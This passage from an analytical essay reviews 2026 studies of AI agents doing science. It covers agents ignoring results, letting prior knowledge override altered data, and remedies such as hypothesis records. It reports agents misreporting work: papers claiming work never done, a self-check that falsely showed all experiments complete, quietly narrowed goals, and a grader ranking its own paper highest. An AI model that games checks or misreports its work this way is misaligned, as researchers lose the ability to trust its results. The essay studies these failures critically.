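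*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks included identifying metals dissolved in a simulated solution and working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and marked how the steps were connected. The researchers searched these labelled records for patterns and found that in 68 percent of them, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 26 percent, the agent revised a belief because a test had refuted it.

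The 68 percent is the share of records with unused evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The 26 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often a revision was needed, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Unused evidence was most common in tasks that mainly required following a procedure, where it appeared in 82 percent of records. The 60 percent in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying, because the evidence mattered more there. The automatic labels agreed with human ones about 96 percent of the time, but the check covered only 25 records.

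*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) also finds that agents usually come across the evidence that would settle a question but often fail to act on it. To find out where agents go wrong, the researchers took 43 recorded investigations, 42 of them by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut each one off just before the diagnosis. Seven models then continued from the same records with varying amounts of help.

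Altering the data shows more directly whether an answer depends on it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this in October 2026 with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different option. They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance. An answer counted as grounded in the evidence only if the agent:

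- answered correctly with the original data,
- changed its answer, or said the data could not settle the question, when the evidence was missing, and
- switched to the newly supported option when the evidence pointed there.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
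| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95 percent accuracy, but only 41 percent of their answers were grounded. Some drop was inevitable, because a grounded answer has to pass three tests. An agent that passed each test 80 percent of the time, independently, would score only 51 percent. The multiple-choice format also lowered the score. When Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from one data set, an agent wrote that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved Claude agents' credit for such answers, without reducing their accuracy on the original data.

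But the format doesn't explain why agents so often kept the original answer when the data supported another option. Claude agents did this in 30 percent of runs. Doing so could be rational, since a biologist who knows that a gene marks a certain type of cell may reasonably suspect a labelling error when one file says otherwise. Dorling's astronomer kept Newton's theory for a similar reason. But a biologist who suspected an error would normally mention it, and in most runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed the data only slightly more often when the reversed result was biologically unremarkable, such as a change in the proportions of different cells (67 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall).

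Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, so the agents could no longer rely on what they knew about the genes. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough, and their prior knowledge had probably been overriding the data.

Automated judges made the problem harder to see. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original answer key and asked it to grade runs on reversed data. A run that followed the evidence had about a 12 percent chance of outscoring one that ignored it. When they told the judge to grade whether the answer followed from the data, that chance rose above 70 percent.

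### Lowering the standard after a failure

People usually save a theory by adding something to it. Le Verrier proposed an extra planet, and Colombe claimed that invisible crystal filled the Moon's valleys. In the clearest cases involving AI agents, the agents instead changed what they counted as success.

For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to published or recent work and wrote down what each would have to achieve. Nine agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted all 15 with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition set for its study, and 114 failed a check for problems such as claiming work the agent had not done. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own, and ranked its own highest.

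The researchers also read the records of 64 attempts themselves and counted three kinds of behaviour, which could occur together:

- In 58 attempts, the agent treated limited checks as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contradictory evidence.
- In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote this down or carried on with a poorer solution.
- In 21, it replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal.

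The figure of 58 includes both careless checking and dismissed evidence, so it overstates how often agents explained evidence away. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments against that same faulty schedule. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete. This was the opposite of a severe test, because the program could not detect an experiment that the agent had forgotten to schedule.

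GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one on part of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. The method also missed its efficiency target and performed worse on three new materials. The agent tried hard to improve the method, then acknowledged these failures and made them the focus of its paper. Its honesty would have satisfied Lakatos, who allowed scientists to continue with a failing programme if they admitted its record. But the agent stopped working on the problem without meeting its main goals.

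Narrowing a goal resembles Freud's 1933 retreat over dreams, because fewer results can count as a failure afterwards. But the scientists had fixed their conditions in advance, so anyone could see that the goal had changed. There is also no evidence that the agents were attached to a theory, as Freud was to his. They may just have been finishing the task.

A user's instructions can also push an agent towards a conclusion. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other for evidence of no connection. Both agents had to use defensible methods, but could choose whom to include and what to adjust for. The first found a small, statistically significant association (p = 0.0006), and the second found essentially none (p =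 0.855). This shows how easily someone can now obtain a respectable analysis for either side. It doesn't show what an agent would do if asked an open question, because both were told which result to look for. Fa and Culjak propose that researchers who use agents should publish their best attempt to refute each result alongside the result.

### Keeping a record of hypotheses

Several groups have tried to make agents revise their hypotheses by having them write down each hypothesis, the evidence about it and how probable it now seems. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe one such system, built around GPT-5.5, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. Its agent can change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check, and can declare the hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. They compared this system with an ordinary planning agent on a question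 about crystal structures, with three runs each. Tests made up 83 percent of the ordinary agent's recorded steps, and none of its steps explicitly updated a belief. With the new system, an update directly followed evidence 78 percent of the time.

Much of this difference was built in, because the system has a tool for updating beliefs and the ordinary agent does not. Across three research questions, the evidence overturned some hypotheses, but none that started above 0.7. As Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, either those hypotheses deserved their high starting points or the agent didn't test them severely. The second possibility is a concern because hypotheses that combined earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported".

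In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, because they also measured whether agents found the right answer. Their system, EpiCompass, marks every experiment as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. It also generates several candidates whenever the agent proposes a new hypothesis, and makes the agent review the whole record before submitting an answer. In a test of discovering altered laws of physics, the share of runs in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognised a conflict but failed to revise its belief fell from 15.7 to 9.5 percent, or from about 38 to 23 of 243 runs.

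The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a simple agent, an agent that runs tests designed to falsify its hypothesis before submitting it, and EpiCompass.

| Task and model | Simple agent | Falsification tests | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Physical laws, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Physical laws, Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
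| Enzyme reactions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Enzyme reactions, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Enzyme reactions, Muse Glimmer 30B | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

Falsification tests alone helped in three of the six cases and hurt in two. An agent that learns its hypothesis has failed still needs a better one, and EpiCompass helps it look for alternatives. The record itself also seems to matter, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on enzyme reactions fell from 79.0 to 67.9 percent when Yu and colleagues removed the step in which it updates its beliefs.

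The gains from EpiCompass suggest, at least for the three models that Yu and colleagues tested, that Ríos-García and colleagues were too broad in concluding that better software around a model could not repair its reasoning. They based that conclusion on the finding that the choice of software accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in success that their analysis explained. But they compared only two simple designs, neither of which kept a record of beliefs.

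Training can also help. Jhaveri and colleagues told the smallest Qwen3 to think in opposites in the number game, then trained it on the tests it had proposed. They then gave it competition mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts at each one it got wrong. It eventually solved 60 percent of one set, up from 33 percent before the training. The largest Qwen3 improved only from 73 to 80 percent, which could be chance.

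No one has tested these remedies on the kind of altered data that Zhang and Li used. A test could give the same reversed evidence to agents with and without a record of their hypotheses. This would show whether the record makes agents follow the data or just leads them to write down more carefully what they already believed.
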